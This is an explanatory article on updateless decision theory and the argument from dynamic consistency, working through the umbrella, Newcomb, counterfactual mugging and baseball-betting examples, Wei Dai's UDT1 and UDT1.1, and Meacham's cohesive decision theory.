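# Updateless decision-making and the argument from consistency over time

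## What is it to decide without updating, and what is consistency over time?

In updateless decision-making, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Most accounts in decision theory, the study of rational choice, instead have the agent revise its probabilities in light of what it has learned and pick the act that looks best now. The two methods usually lead to the same act. When they differ, an agent who revises can often see in advance that it will later do something it would now prevent if it could. Defenders of updateless choice base their main argument on this conflict, since they hold that a rational agent should be consistent over time.

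### Expected utility, updating and policies

Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed. Studying raises that chance, so the expected utility of studying must be calculated with the probability of passing if he studies.

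Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Out of 100 typical mornings, 40 begin cloudy, and it rains on 30 of those. The other 60 begin clear, and it rains on 10 of those. Carrying the umbrella is worth 7 to her in any weather. Going without it is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one.

Before she looks outside, she gives rain a probability of 40%. This is her prior, the probability she starts from before the observation. When she sees clouds, only the 40 cloudy mornings matter, and 30 of those turn wet, so her probability rises to 75%. In symbols, P(rain | clouds) = P(rain and clouds) / P(clouds) = 0.30 / 0.40. This step is called conditioning, or updating, and its result is her posterior. A clear sky would have lowered her probability to 10 in 60, about 17%.

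An updateful agent picks the act with the highest expected utility under the posterior. On a cloudy morning, going without an umbrella has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and carrying one has 7, so she carries it. On a clear morning, going without has an expected utility of about 8.3, so she leaves it at home.

She could also have decided the night before by choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies.

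| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Always carry | 7.0 |
| Never carry | 6.0 |
| Carry only when cloudy | 7.8 |
| Carry only when clear | 5.2 |

The best of these, carrying only when cloudy, is the ex ante optimal policy ("ex ante" means "from beforehand"). An updateless agent finds that row of the table, looks out of the window, and does what the row lists for the sky she sees. She uses the observation to tell which part of the plan applies, but still judges the plan by the probabilities she had before looking. The name "updateless" can mislead, because she does not ignore the sky. Someone who did would carry the umbrella every day and average 7.0.

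Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the procedure in the same order. The agent considers the possible maps from observations to actions, selects the best one, and then applies it to what it observes. They present this as one of two ideas behind the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. They also grant that conditioning on the observation is usually the best policy, and the umbrella example shows why. What she does on clear mornings doesn't affect how cloudy mornings turn out, so she can choose an action for each kind of morning separately, and she makes the same choices as the updateful agent.

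### Newcomb's problem

In the student's case, the "if" in "the probability of passing if he studies" might refer to what studying would cause, or to what one should expect on learning that he studied. The two readings agree about the exam, but the physicist William Newcomb thought of a case in which they differ, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes: a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone.

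Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent evaluates an act by what she should expect given that she performs it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so she takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she evaluates an act by what it would cause. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, and whatever it contains, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both.

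The predictor need not be perfect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through a version in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. Under CDT, the probability *p* that the box is full is the same whichever act she chooses, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*.

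Cooper and colleagues also ask what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time. An agent who reasons evidentially would have wanted to commit to taking one box. For an agent who reasons causally, the answer depends on which earlier time is chosen. If the predictor works from her DNA at birth, then at any time after her birth a follower of CDT still favours taking both boxes, because the prediction has already been made. The phrase "the plan that looked best beforehand" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies the earlier time and the decision theory used to judge the plan.

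### Consistency over time

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to choose, she never strictly prefers to depart from the plan she ranked best beforehand. Economists define this property over pairs of plans. Suppose *f* and *g* are two plans and *A* is a piece of news the agent might receive. A third plan follows *f* if *A* is true and *g* otherwise. Dynamic consistency requires that the agent prefer *f* to *g* after learning *A* exactly when she prefers the third plan to *g* beforehand. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) distinguishes this condition from another, that the agent's tastes stay the same after she receives information. An agent can satisfy the condition on tastes and still violate dynamic consistency.

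Economists normally treat dynamic consistency as a reason to update. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews their standard justification, which is that an agent who maximises expected utility with stable tastes is dynamically consistent if and only if the agent can be represented as conditioning on signals, given some view of how the signals arise. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) considers models in which a sender chooses what information a receiver will get, and notes that a receiver who conditions in the ordinary way does equally well by fixing a complete plan in advance or by choosing after the message arrives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states that an agent with a given prior who conditions on the data is dynamically consistent in any decision problem. This claim covers only problems like the umbrella one, in which the world does not respond to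 the plan itself, and in those problems an argument from consistency gives no reason to stop updating.

The familiar failures of consistency come instead from impatience. Many people would rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. Some of the same people would take $100 now over $200 in a week, even though this is the same choice faced a year later.

A simple model reproduces the pattern. Suppose an agent divides the value of any reward by 1 + 2*d*, where *d* is the delay in weeks. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting (the rate is unrealistically steep, to keep the numbers simple). A year ahead, the $100 is worth about $0.95 to her and the $200 about $1.87, so she plans to wait for the $200. When the year is up, the $100 is worth $100 and the $200 only about $67. Her preference switches when the $100 is half a week away.

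Exponential discounting avoids the flip. It multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ for each week of delay, so the later $200 is worth 2δ times the earlier $100, however far away the pair is. An exponential discounter may be patient or impatient, but her preference between the two rewards stays the same as they get closer. Ainslie points out in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* that any other curved discount function will reverse the preference between some pairs of rewards simply because time passes.

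The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a person can act against her own plans and soon regret it. For example, she plans to save for retirement, but as each chance to save comes near, she prefers one more small indulgence, so she never saves. If she knows this about herself, she has foreseeable regret, meaning she knows she will later choose what she now wishes to prevent. She then has a motive for self-binding, which means irrevocably fixing her later choice in advance, perhaps by having her employer divert part of her pay into a locked account.

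Nothing she learns explains the change. Ainslie's *“Eyes open” self-control* defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for the poorer option "in the absence of any new information about its value". Her desire for each reward changes, so a critic can fault her tastes without faulting how she handles information.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov described a case in which a conflict arises even though the agent's tastes stay fixed. The case involves Omega, a completely honest being who can predict what the agent would do in circumstances that never occur.

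Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100 as a result. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. She correctly believes all of this. Should she pay?

By the prior, each side of the coin has probability one half. A policy of refusing is worth $0: she loses nothing on tails, and Omega, foreseeing the refusal, gives her nothing on heads. A policy of paying is worth

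0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

After she sees tails, her probability for heads is zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she ranks the paying policy highest before the toss but wants to abandon it after tails.

Each entry in the umbrella plan could be chosen separately. Here, the entry under "tails" also determines what she receives on heads, because Omega's payment depends on that entry, so the general agreement between planning ahead and updating does not extend to this case.

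Nesov ruled out several easy reasons for paying. The deal happens only once, so the agent has no reputation to protect and no later rounds to gain from. She first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she could not have committed herself beforehand. With earlier notice, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused, which would have made paying $100 cheaper than refusing. An agent who expected to refuse on tails would give up to $4,950 for such a contract before the toss. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so that readers would not suppose that another copy of the agent collects the $10,000 in some branch of a quantum universe.

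CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, but followers of both refuse to pay Omega once they have updated on tails. A follower of CDT refuses because paying would cause only a loss. A follower of EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but here she has ruled out heads, and given tails, paying is correlated with being $100 poorer. She may change her mind if she suspects that she is part of Omega's simulation. The conflict comes from judging the act by posterior probabilities, so switching from causal to evidential reasoning does not remove it.

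The figure of $4,950 depends on the two halves in the sum. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a later post on the same site, traces them to the agent's uncertainty before Omega reported the toss. They are prior probabilities, which she no longer holds when she chooses.

Nesov's version gave the problem its name, but the structure is a little older. A comment beneath *Counterfactual Mugging* points to a case that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 and credited to Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives a gold coin to anyone who would have given a penny if a beggar had been there instead. A selfish traveller who meets a beggar gains nothing by giving the penny, but it is still better to set out with a plan to give.

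The same problem can arise without Omega's offer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a simple card game as equivalent. Alice draws a card at random, High or Low, and may show it to another player, Bob, who reasons well about how she plays. Suppose that she must then pay, in dollars, the square of the probability Bob gives to her card being High. If she holds Low, showing it reduces her payment to zero, so she is tempted to show it. But if she always shows Low, Bob can infer that any card she hides is High, and she pays $1 each time she draws one, or 50 cents a round on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she pays 25 cents every round. The better plan requires her, when she holds Low, to give up a sure saving of 25 cents in order to reduce what she would have paid if she had drawn High.

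The discounter's problem might only be a flaw in her preferences, which discounting at a constant rate would fix. The agent facing Omega wants more money throughout, and she revised her probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. Perhaps she has done nothing wrong, since people often have good reason to drop a plan when they learn something new, and she has learned that the coin came up tails. But an agent who would pay thousands of dollars to stop herself from making a choice, and makes it anyway, may have a defect in how she decides. If she does, we still need to ask whether choosing without updating would correct it.

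## When does the best plan differ from the best choice in the moment?

An updateful agent and a planner agree about the umbrella but disagree about Omega's $100. When an agent makes a single choice after an observation, two conditions together guarantee that planning and updating agree. Of these two problems, only the umbrella problem meets both conditions.

### The agreement theorem

Suppose an agent makes one observation, *o*, and then chooses an act. Let *s* stand for everything else that affects her payoff, such as whether it rains. A policy π assigns an act π(*o*) to each observation. The conditions are:

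- Separate payoffs: what she gets after an observation depends only on *s* and on the act she takes there. What she would have done after a different observation makes no difference.
- Fixed probabilities: each combination of observation and state has the same probability whichever policy she follows.

Write *u*(*s*, *a*) for the utility of act *a* in state *s*. If both conditions hold, the expected utility of a policy under the prior is

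V(π) = Σₒ Σₛ P(*o*, *s*) × *u*(*s*, π(*o*)).

Since P(*o*, *s*) = P(*o*) × P(*s* | *o*), grouping the sum by observation gives

V(π) = Σₒ P(*o*) × E[*u*(*s*, π(*o*)) | *o*].

This sum has one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the policy's entry for that observation. If she changes her entry for clouds, the term for clear skies stays the same. She therefore maximises the total by maximising each term separately. P(*o*) multiplies the whole term, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The rest of the term is the act's expected utility under the posterior, which is what an updateful agent maximises. By picking the best act after each observation, she follows an ex ante optimal policy.

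Conversely, an optimal policy lists a best act for every observation that has some chance of occurring, because replacing an inferior act with a better one would raise the total. The policy can list any act for an observation with probability zero, since that observation adds nothing to the total.

Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, illustrates the agreement with a two-stage urn problem. Suppose the urn holds 40 amber balls, 20 blue and 30 green, and someone draws one at random. The agent can take a safe option that pays $45 if the ball is amber or blue. Or she can wait to hear whether the ball is green and, if it isn't, bet on amber or on blue for a prize of $90. A green ball pays the same amount under every plan.

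| Plan | Expected value if green pays $90 | Expected value if green pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | $60 | $30 |
| Wait, then bet on amber | $70 | $40 |
| Wait, then bet on blue | $50 | $20 |

The best plan is to wait and then bet on amber. If she waits and hears that the ball is not green, her probability for amber rises to 40/60. The amber bet is then worth $60 and the blue bet $30, so she bets on amber as planned. Before the draw, the amber plan was worth only $20 more than the blue plan, because she had only a two-thirds chance of getting to bet. The prize for green adds the same amount to every row, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

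As Siniscalchi notes, an agent with stable tastes who maximises expected utility and conditions on what she learns can solve such problems backwards. She works out what she would do at the last stage, then chooses at the first stage with that in mind, and the result is also the best plan. (Agents whose preferences do not fit expected utility can be inconsistent even with this urn.)

### When one act changes the payoff elsewhere

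Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition of separate payoffs. The value of a policy is

V(π) = ½ × *u*(heads, π) + ½ × *u*(tails, π(tails)),

where the payoff on heads is $10,000 if π lists "pay" under tails, and nothing otherwise. The entry for tails now appears in both terms. Changing it from "refuse" to "pay" lowers the tails term by $50 and raises the heads term by $5,000. An updateful agent who has seen tails counts only the loss.

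The same thing happens in the card game between Alice and Bob. If Alice keeps a Low card hidden, she pays 25 cents more on that card. But then Bob can't infer that a hidden card is High, which saves her 75 cents whenever she draws High.

A problem can violate the condition without causing any conflict. If Omega offered only $50 on heads, a policy of paying would lose $100 half the time and gain $50 the other half, for an average loss of $25. Refusing would then be both the best plan and the best act. The conflict begins once the prize multiplied by the probability of heads exceeds $100 multiplied by the probability of tails, which for a fair coin means a prize above $100.

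One can also describe the failure by treating Omega's forecast as part of the state *s*. The agent's payoff then depends only on the coin, the forecast and her act, so the payoffs are separate. But the probabilities are no longer fixed, because the probability that Omega forecasts "she pays" depends on her policy.

### When the policy changes what the agent is likely to see

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argued that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and that followers of EDT sometimes can. His best-known example involves bets on baseball, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) presents it as a series of ten games.

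The New York Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Boston Red Sox. Before every game, an agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

| Announcement | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | +$1 | +$2 |
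| "You will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |

A follower of EDT conditions on the announcement she hears. Whichever it is, the Red Sox bet is then worth $1 more than the Yankees bet, so she always bets on the Red Sox. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, finishing $7 down. With a fixed plan of betting on the Yankees, she could expect to win nine times and lose once, finishing $7 up.

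Her payoffs are separate, since what she gets after an announcement depends only on the bet she places then. But the probabilities are not fixed. Someone who always bets on the Yankees hears "you will win" before 90% of games, while someone who always bets on the Red Sox hears it before 10%. For a single game, the two policies are worth

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70.

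If "you will win" had the same probability under both policies, the Red Sox policy would be $1 better whatever that probability was, and planning and updating would lead to the same bet.

Plans that vary with the announcement don't help. Suppose someone plans to bet on the Red Sox if she hears "win" and on the Yankees if she hears "lose". If the Yankees are going to win, neither announcement can be true. Meacham stipulates that people with such dispositions are not allowed to bet.

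Arntzenius states his objection as a principle called Desire Reflection, which requires that an act's desirability now equal the average desirability the agent expects it to have later. Take a bettor who knows she will bet on the Red Sox. Before the announcement, she values a bet on the Yankees at $0.70. There is a 10% chance that she will hear "win", which would make a Yankees bet worth $1 to her, and a 90% chance that she will hear "lose", which would make it worth −$2. On average, she expects to value it at −$1.70.

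The mismatch arises because EDT evaluates acts using probabilities conditional on those acts. An agent's ordinary probabilities, averaged over the news she might receive, always equal her present ones, but this can fail for her probabilities conditional on an act, because the act may itself be evidence about which news she will receive. Arntzenius argues that followers of CDT satisfy the principle. Meacham likewise holds that they bet on the Yankees throughout, since nothing in the announcement could affect the game.

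In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages returns over the wrong set of acts. The second objection has some appeal because, among bets that follow "you will win", those on the Red Sox return $2 and those on the Yankees return $1. This may be enough to defend each Red Sox bet as rational, but the conflict over time remains, because before each announcement the bettor still prefers the Yankees plan and would pay up to $1.40 to be held to it.

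The same condition fails in a version of Newcomb's problem that Meacham takes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees their contents before choosing. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see, because that gets them $1,000 more than taking only the first. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty. Someone who would take only the first box, whatever she saw, would usually find $1,000,000 in it. How likely the agent is to see a full box depends on her policy, and a follower of EDT would rank the one-box policy higher before looking.

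In these cases, a follower of EDT can condition on either her next act or her whole policy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found these two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of actions and observations, but only one way to extend CDT.

### Inconsistency without surprising news

The baseball bettor and the agent facing Omega abandon their plans because of something they learn. Followers of CDT can end up in a similar position without learning anything unexpected. The philosopher Arif Ahmed gives an example called Newcomb Insurance in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

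The agent first faces a Newcomb problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that she would take one box, and nothing if it forecast two. After she chooses, but before she learns what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

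| Plan | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* solves the problem by working backwards from the bet. When the time comes to bet, the agent is almost certain that the forecast was right, so she bets "accurate". Knowing this in advance, she may take one box if she is confident that the predictor forecast one, or two boxes if she is confident that it forecast two. But whatever the forecast was, either choice followed by the "accurate" bet pays $50 less than the other choice followed by the "inaccurate" bet. By CDT's own standard, a plan with the "inaccurate" bet is therefore better.

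A follower of EDT, by contrast, carries out the plan she ranks highest in this case. She ranks taking one box and betting "accurate" highest because she expects $125 from it.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces the conflict to how CDT treats the agent's own acts. While deciding how many boxes to take, the agent ignores what each option would indicate about the forecast. Once she has chosen, her choice is a fact about the past, and she uses it as evidence when she bets. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong because it can lead an agent into a guaranteed loss.

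In the original case, no plan in the table is a stable choice for a follower of CDT. If she were sure she would take two boxes and bet "inaccurate", she would expect to lose $25 and would prefer to take one box. If she were sure she would take one box and bet "inaccurate", she would prefer to take two. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz therefore also lets her toss a fair coin at the first stage to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land.

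Tossing the coin and betting "inaccurate" is worth $75 on average. It is the only plan that looks at least as good to her as every other when she is sure she will follow it, so a follower of CDT who could choose a whole plan at once would choose this one. When she chooses one step at a time, she can also settle on taking one box and then betting "accurate", which she expects to pay $125. The version of CDT that Schwarz favours requires her to pick the best of her stable options, so she takes one box and does not carry out the coin plan. A more permissive version allows any stable option, so its followers can carry out the coin plan.

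She does better by choosing step by step. If she could fix both choices in advance, the predictor would foresee a coin toss and would be as likely as not to leave the box empty, so Schwarz advises her not to commit in advance. Her acts differ from her plan, but she doesn't have the foreseeable regret of someone who wishes she could stop her later self.

A comment beneath Schwarz's post describes a case in which the agent does lose money. She picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with, left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose she picks A. If the predictor forecast that she would keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If it forecast that she would exchange it, A holds the bill and B is empty.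 Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so she pays $60 for it, although she could have picked B at the start for nothing. Schwarz calls the case worrying. He thinks she should keep her box if the predictor cannot foresee how she will settle an undecided choice.

Schwarz argues that a mismatch between plan and act is not always a fault. At each stage, the agent controls only her current choice and should treat her later choices like those of another person. Two people who each do the best they can may still get a result that is worse for both than what they could have achieved together, and nobody concludes that either of them chose badly. On his view, when the agent compares whole plans, she imagines control she lacks. If he is right, a rational agent can fail to carry out her best plan even when her tastes are stable and nothing surprising happens.

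Updating on observations cannot be the source of every inconsistency between plans and choices, because the agent in Newcomb Insurance receives no outside information that she could ignore. Memory loss and infinite series of choices can also make the best plan differ from the best choice in the moment.

### What the arguments for updating assume

Philosophers who defend conditioning also use the prior to judge plans. One of their main arguments is the diachronic Dutch book argument, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. It uses a set of bets, spread over time, that together lose money whatever happens.

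The umbrella owner's prior gives clouds a probability of 40%, and rain a probability of 75% given clouds. If she plans to assign rain a probability of only 60% when she sees clouds, a bookmaker who knows this can make three trades with her.

1. Before she looks outside, he sells her a ticket for $75 that pays $100 if it rains. He will refund her if the sky is clear.
2. At the same time, they make a side bet. He pays her $9 if the sky is cloudy, and she pays him $6 if it is clear.
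3. If the sky is cloudy, he buys the ticket back for $60.

She considers every trade fair when she makes it. Yet on a cloudy morning she loses $15 on the ticket and gains $9 from the side bet, and on a clear morning she gets her refund and loses $6. She is $6 worse off whatever the weather. If she had planned to move to 75%, she would have refused to sell the ticket back for less than $75, and the scheme would have failed. (If her planned probability were above 75%, the bookmaker would reverse the trades.)

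The problem can't be seen in any single trade, only in the whole plan as viewed before the observation. The argument also needs both conditions of the agreement theorem, and they hold here. The payoffs are separate because the price of the ticket on a cloudy morning depends only on what she accepts then. The probabilities are fixed because her plan for revising her beliefs has no effect on the weather.

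In 1976, P. M. Brown gave an argument based on expected utility instead of sure losses. Brown asks which rule for revising probabilities has the highest expected utility under the prior, given that the agent will use her revised probabilities to choose an act. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the proof, which takes the best act for each possible piece of evidence, multiplies its expected utility by the probability of that evidence, and adds up the results. This is in effect the agreement theorem. The payoffs are separate because the proof assigns a utility to each pair of act and world, and the probabilities are fixed because it uses the same prior to assess every rule.

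Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replace practical payoffs with epistemic utility, a measure of how good it is to hold certain beliefs in a given world. One such measure penalises a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain on a cloudy morning is 75%, then assigning rain a probability of 75% has an expected penalty of 0.1875, while assigning it 60% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Greaves and Wallace prove that conditioning maximises expected epistemic utility. Their argument also relies on both conditions, since it assumes that the score after an observation depends only on the world and the beliefs adopted then, and that choosing an updating rule doesn't change how likely each world is.

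*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew 2023) gives another argument for conditioning, without comparing complete plans. It returns to a proposal that Pettigrew once made with Hannes Leitgeb and later gave up. After receiving evidence, the agent adds up prior probability times accuracy over only the worlds that her evidence leaves open. Conditioning produces the beliefs with the highest total. The same restricted sum, applied to the money in Omega's offer, gives −$50 for paying and $0 for refusing. But someone who thinks the agent should pay has no reason to accept the restriction when choosing an act, since it leaves out the $10,000 from the start.

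In counterfactual mugging, the arguments that compare plans give different results for belief and for action. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs after tails does not depend on what she would have believed after heads, so Greaves and Wallace's argument still applies, and she should be certain that the coin landed tails. Brown's proof no longer applies to her choice about the $100, because her payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails. But if she judges policies by their expected utility under the prior, as Brown does, she should pay. She can therefore update her beliefs in the ordinary way and still have a reason to act on the best plan, and this reason comes from the same standard that supports updating in ordinary problems.

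## How does an updateless procedure choose?

The umbrella owner ranked four policies before she looked outside. The first published updateless procedure was run after the observation and compared only responses to that observation, although it still evaluated them using the prior. This shortcut can fail when the best response to one observation depends on how the agent would have responded to another.

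### Dai's first version

Wei Dai described the procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of August 2009. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains everything the AI remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y, the AI's decision.

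Dai treats the world as a program that runs the agent's decision procedure, S, inside it. If S returns Y on input X, it does so everywhere the world program calls it with X. The choice also fixes the output of any procedure logically equivalent to S, such as a predictor's perfect model of the agent.

The AI may not know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of candidates. He also gives it a utility function over execution histories, which are complete records of what happens when the programs run, and a "mathematical intuition", which estimates how likely each history would be if S returned a given output.

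McAllister (2011) formalizes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let E be a list of histories, one for each candidate program, and let U(E) be the utility of that list.

1. The algorithm receives an input X.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would run as E describes if it returned Y on input X.
3. It calculates the expected utility of each output: EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summing over every E.
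4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The algorithm uses the input X to identify which of its responses it is choosing. It does not remove the histories in which it receives a different input, or rescale the probabilities of the remaining histories.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which he writes as a short program (his version swaps heads and tails). The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs S with the input "tails" and deducts the $100 if S returns "pay". On heads, the program runs Omega's forecast of what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "pay". If Omega is always right, returning "pay" has an expected payoff $4,950 higher than returning "refuse", even though the input is "tails". The paying policy had the same advantage before the toss.

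The agent would still pay if Omega were much less reliable. Paying costs $50 on average. If returning "pay" raises the probability that Omega forecasts "pay" by *d*, it gains an average of 0.5 × *d* × $10,000, or $5,000*d*. The agent therefore pays whenever *d* is more than one percentage point.

Dai leaves two large problems open. One is how the mathematical intuition should assign probabilities to logical facts, including facts about what S itself would return. The other is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Until someone solves them, the procedure defines which output is best but gives no practical way to find it.

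### A coordination problem

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. She gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. She should take $20 whichever way it lands, but Dai's first procedure doesn't guarantee that she will.

Suppose she sees heads, and let *q* be her probability that she would take $20 on tails. Assume for now that her choice on heads is no evidence about her choice on tails. Under the prior, taking $20 on heads has an expected value of $20 × *q*, because she gets $20 on either face if her choices match and nothing if they don't. Taking $10 has an expected value of $10 × (1 − *q*). So she takes $10 if *q* is below one third.

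If she starts out fairly sure that she would take $10 on tails, she takes $10 when she sees heads. If she sees tails instead, she reasons the same way about heads and takes $10 again. Her expectation is correct, and she gets $10 every time when she could have had $20. She can't do better by changing her choice on only one face, because then the two choices would differ and she would get nothing.

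She could expect her two choices to match because the same algorithm makes both, and this would lead her to take $20. But the same expectation does harm in other problems. Suppose she must say "A" or "B" after seeing the coin, and she gets $10 only if she would have given the other answer on the other face. If she is certain that her two answers match, she expects to get nothing whichever answer she gives, so she has no reason to prefer either. If she then breaks ties the same way on both faces, she never gets the $10.

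### Choosing the whole policy

Dai corrected the fault in a follow-up post in February 2010. He named the new version UDT1.1 and the old one UDT1. The new version chooses among complete policies, as the umbrella owner did. In McAllister's notation, where *f* is a policy, the steps are:

1. For each policy *f*, the algorithm estimates M(*f*, E), the probability that the programs would run as E describes if it followed *f*.
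2. It calculates EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), again summing over every E.
3. It selects the policy with the highest expected utility, *f*\*.
4. When it receives an input X, it returns *f*\*(X), the output that this policy lists for X.

In the first coin problem, taking $20 on both faces is worth $20, taking $10 on both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent chooses the first policy and takes $20. She no longer needs to guess what she would do on the other face, because each policy specifies it.

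In the second coin problem, the policies "A on heads, B on tails" and "B on heads, A on tails" tie. The tie does no harm if she breaks it by a fixed rule. The calculation that selects *f*\* doesn't use the input, so she chooses the same policy whichever face she sees, and her answers to heads and tails differ as required.

An agent that remembers *f*\* never has to calculate expected utilities again, but the first calculation can be very large. With two possible acts and ten possible observations there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and with thirty observations there are more than a billion. A complex agent would need some way to find a good policy without listing them all.

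### What the agent does with evidence

Like the umbrella owner, an updateless AI still responds to what it observes, and Dai's second example shows how. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and its goal is the highest average total score.

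The AI's input is the list of colours drawn so far, and the best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. The AI starts with 1/2. If the first ball is red, it moves to 4/9, and if the second is also red, to 3/8. An agent who conditions on each draw states the same probabilities.

The updateless AI also reaches 4/9, but by choosing what to state after one red ball so as to maximise its average score over all the orders of drawing. Its choice affects the score only in the orders that begin with red. In 4/9 of those the second ball is also red, so stating 4/9 gives the highest average. The orders that begin with white keep their full prior probability in the average, but they don't influence the choice, because their score is the same whatever the AI would have stated after a red ball.

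Dai points out that the algorithm can leave a world out of the calculation if that world never calls it with the present input and is logically independent of its output. In the urn, the orders that begin with white meet both conditions. In counterfactual mugging, the world where the coin lands heads meets only the first. That world never gives S the input "tails", but Omega's forecast there depends on what S would return for that input. The agent who sees tails therefore still counts the $10,000, even though she knows how the coin landed.

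### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham, a philosopher, arrived at a similar rule by asking what an agent would have wanted to bind herself to do. He calls it cohesive decision theory. It ranks what he calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy lists an act for every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her credences (her probabilities) at the time, her utilities at the time, and the acts available to her. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy is

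CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : CS) × *iu*(*w*ᵢ).

- CS is the proposition that she will act in accordance with the strategy.
- *w*ᵢ is one of the possible worlds, and the sum runs over all of them.
- *iu*(*w*ᵢ) is the utility of that world according to her initial utilities.
- *ic*(*w*ᵢ : CS) is the probability of that world on the supposition that she follows the strategy, according to her initial credences.

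The agent finds a strategy with the highest total and performs the act it lists for the problem in front of her. She needn't have made a plan earlier or have unusual willpower, since her choice depends only on which strategy is best by her initial credences. Meacham considers several answers to what counts as her initial credences.

The colon in the formula is a placeholder with two possible readings. In the evidential version, *ic*(*w*ᵢ : CS) is her initial credence in *w*ᵢ conditional on CS. In the causal version, it is her initial credence in *w*ᵢ "imaged" on CS. Imaging moves each world's probability to the world that would have been actual if she had followed the strategy, so facts that her strategy doesn't affect keep their probabilities.

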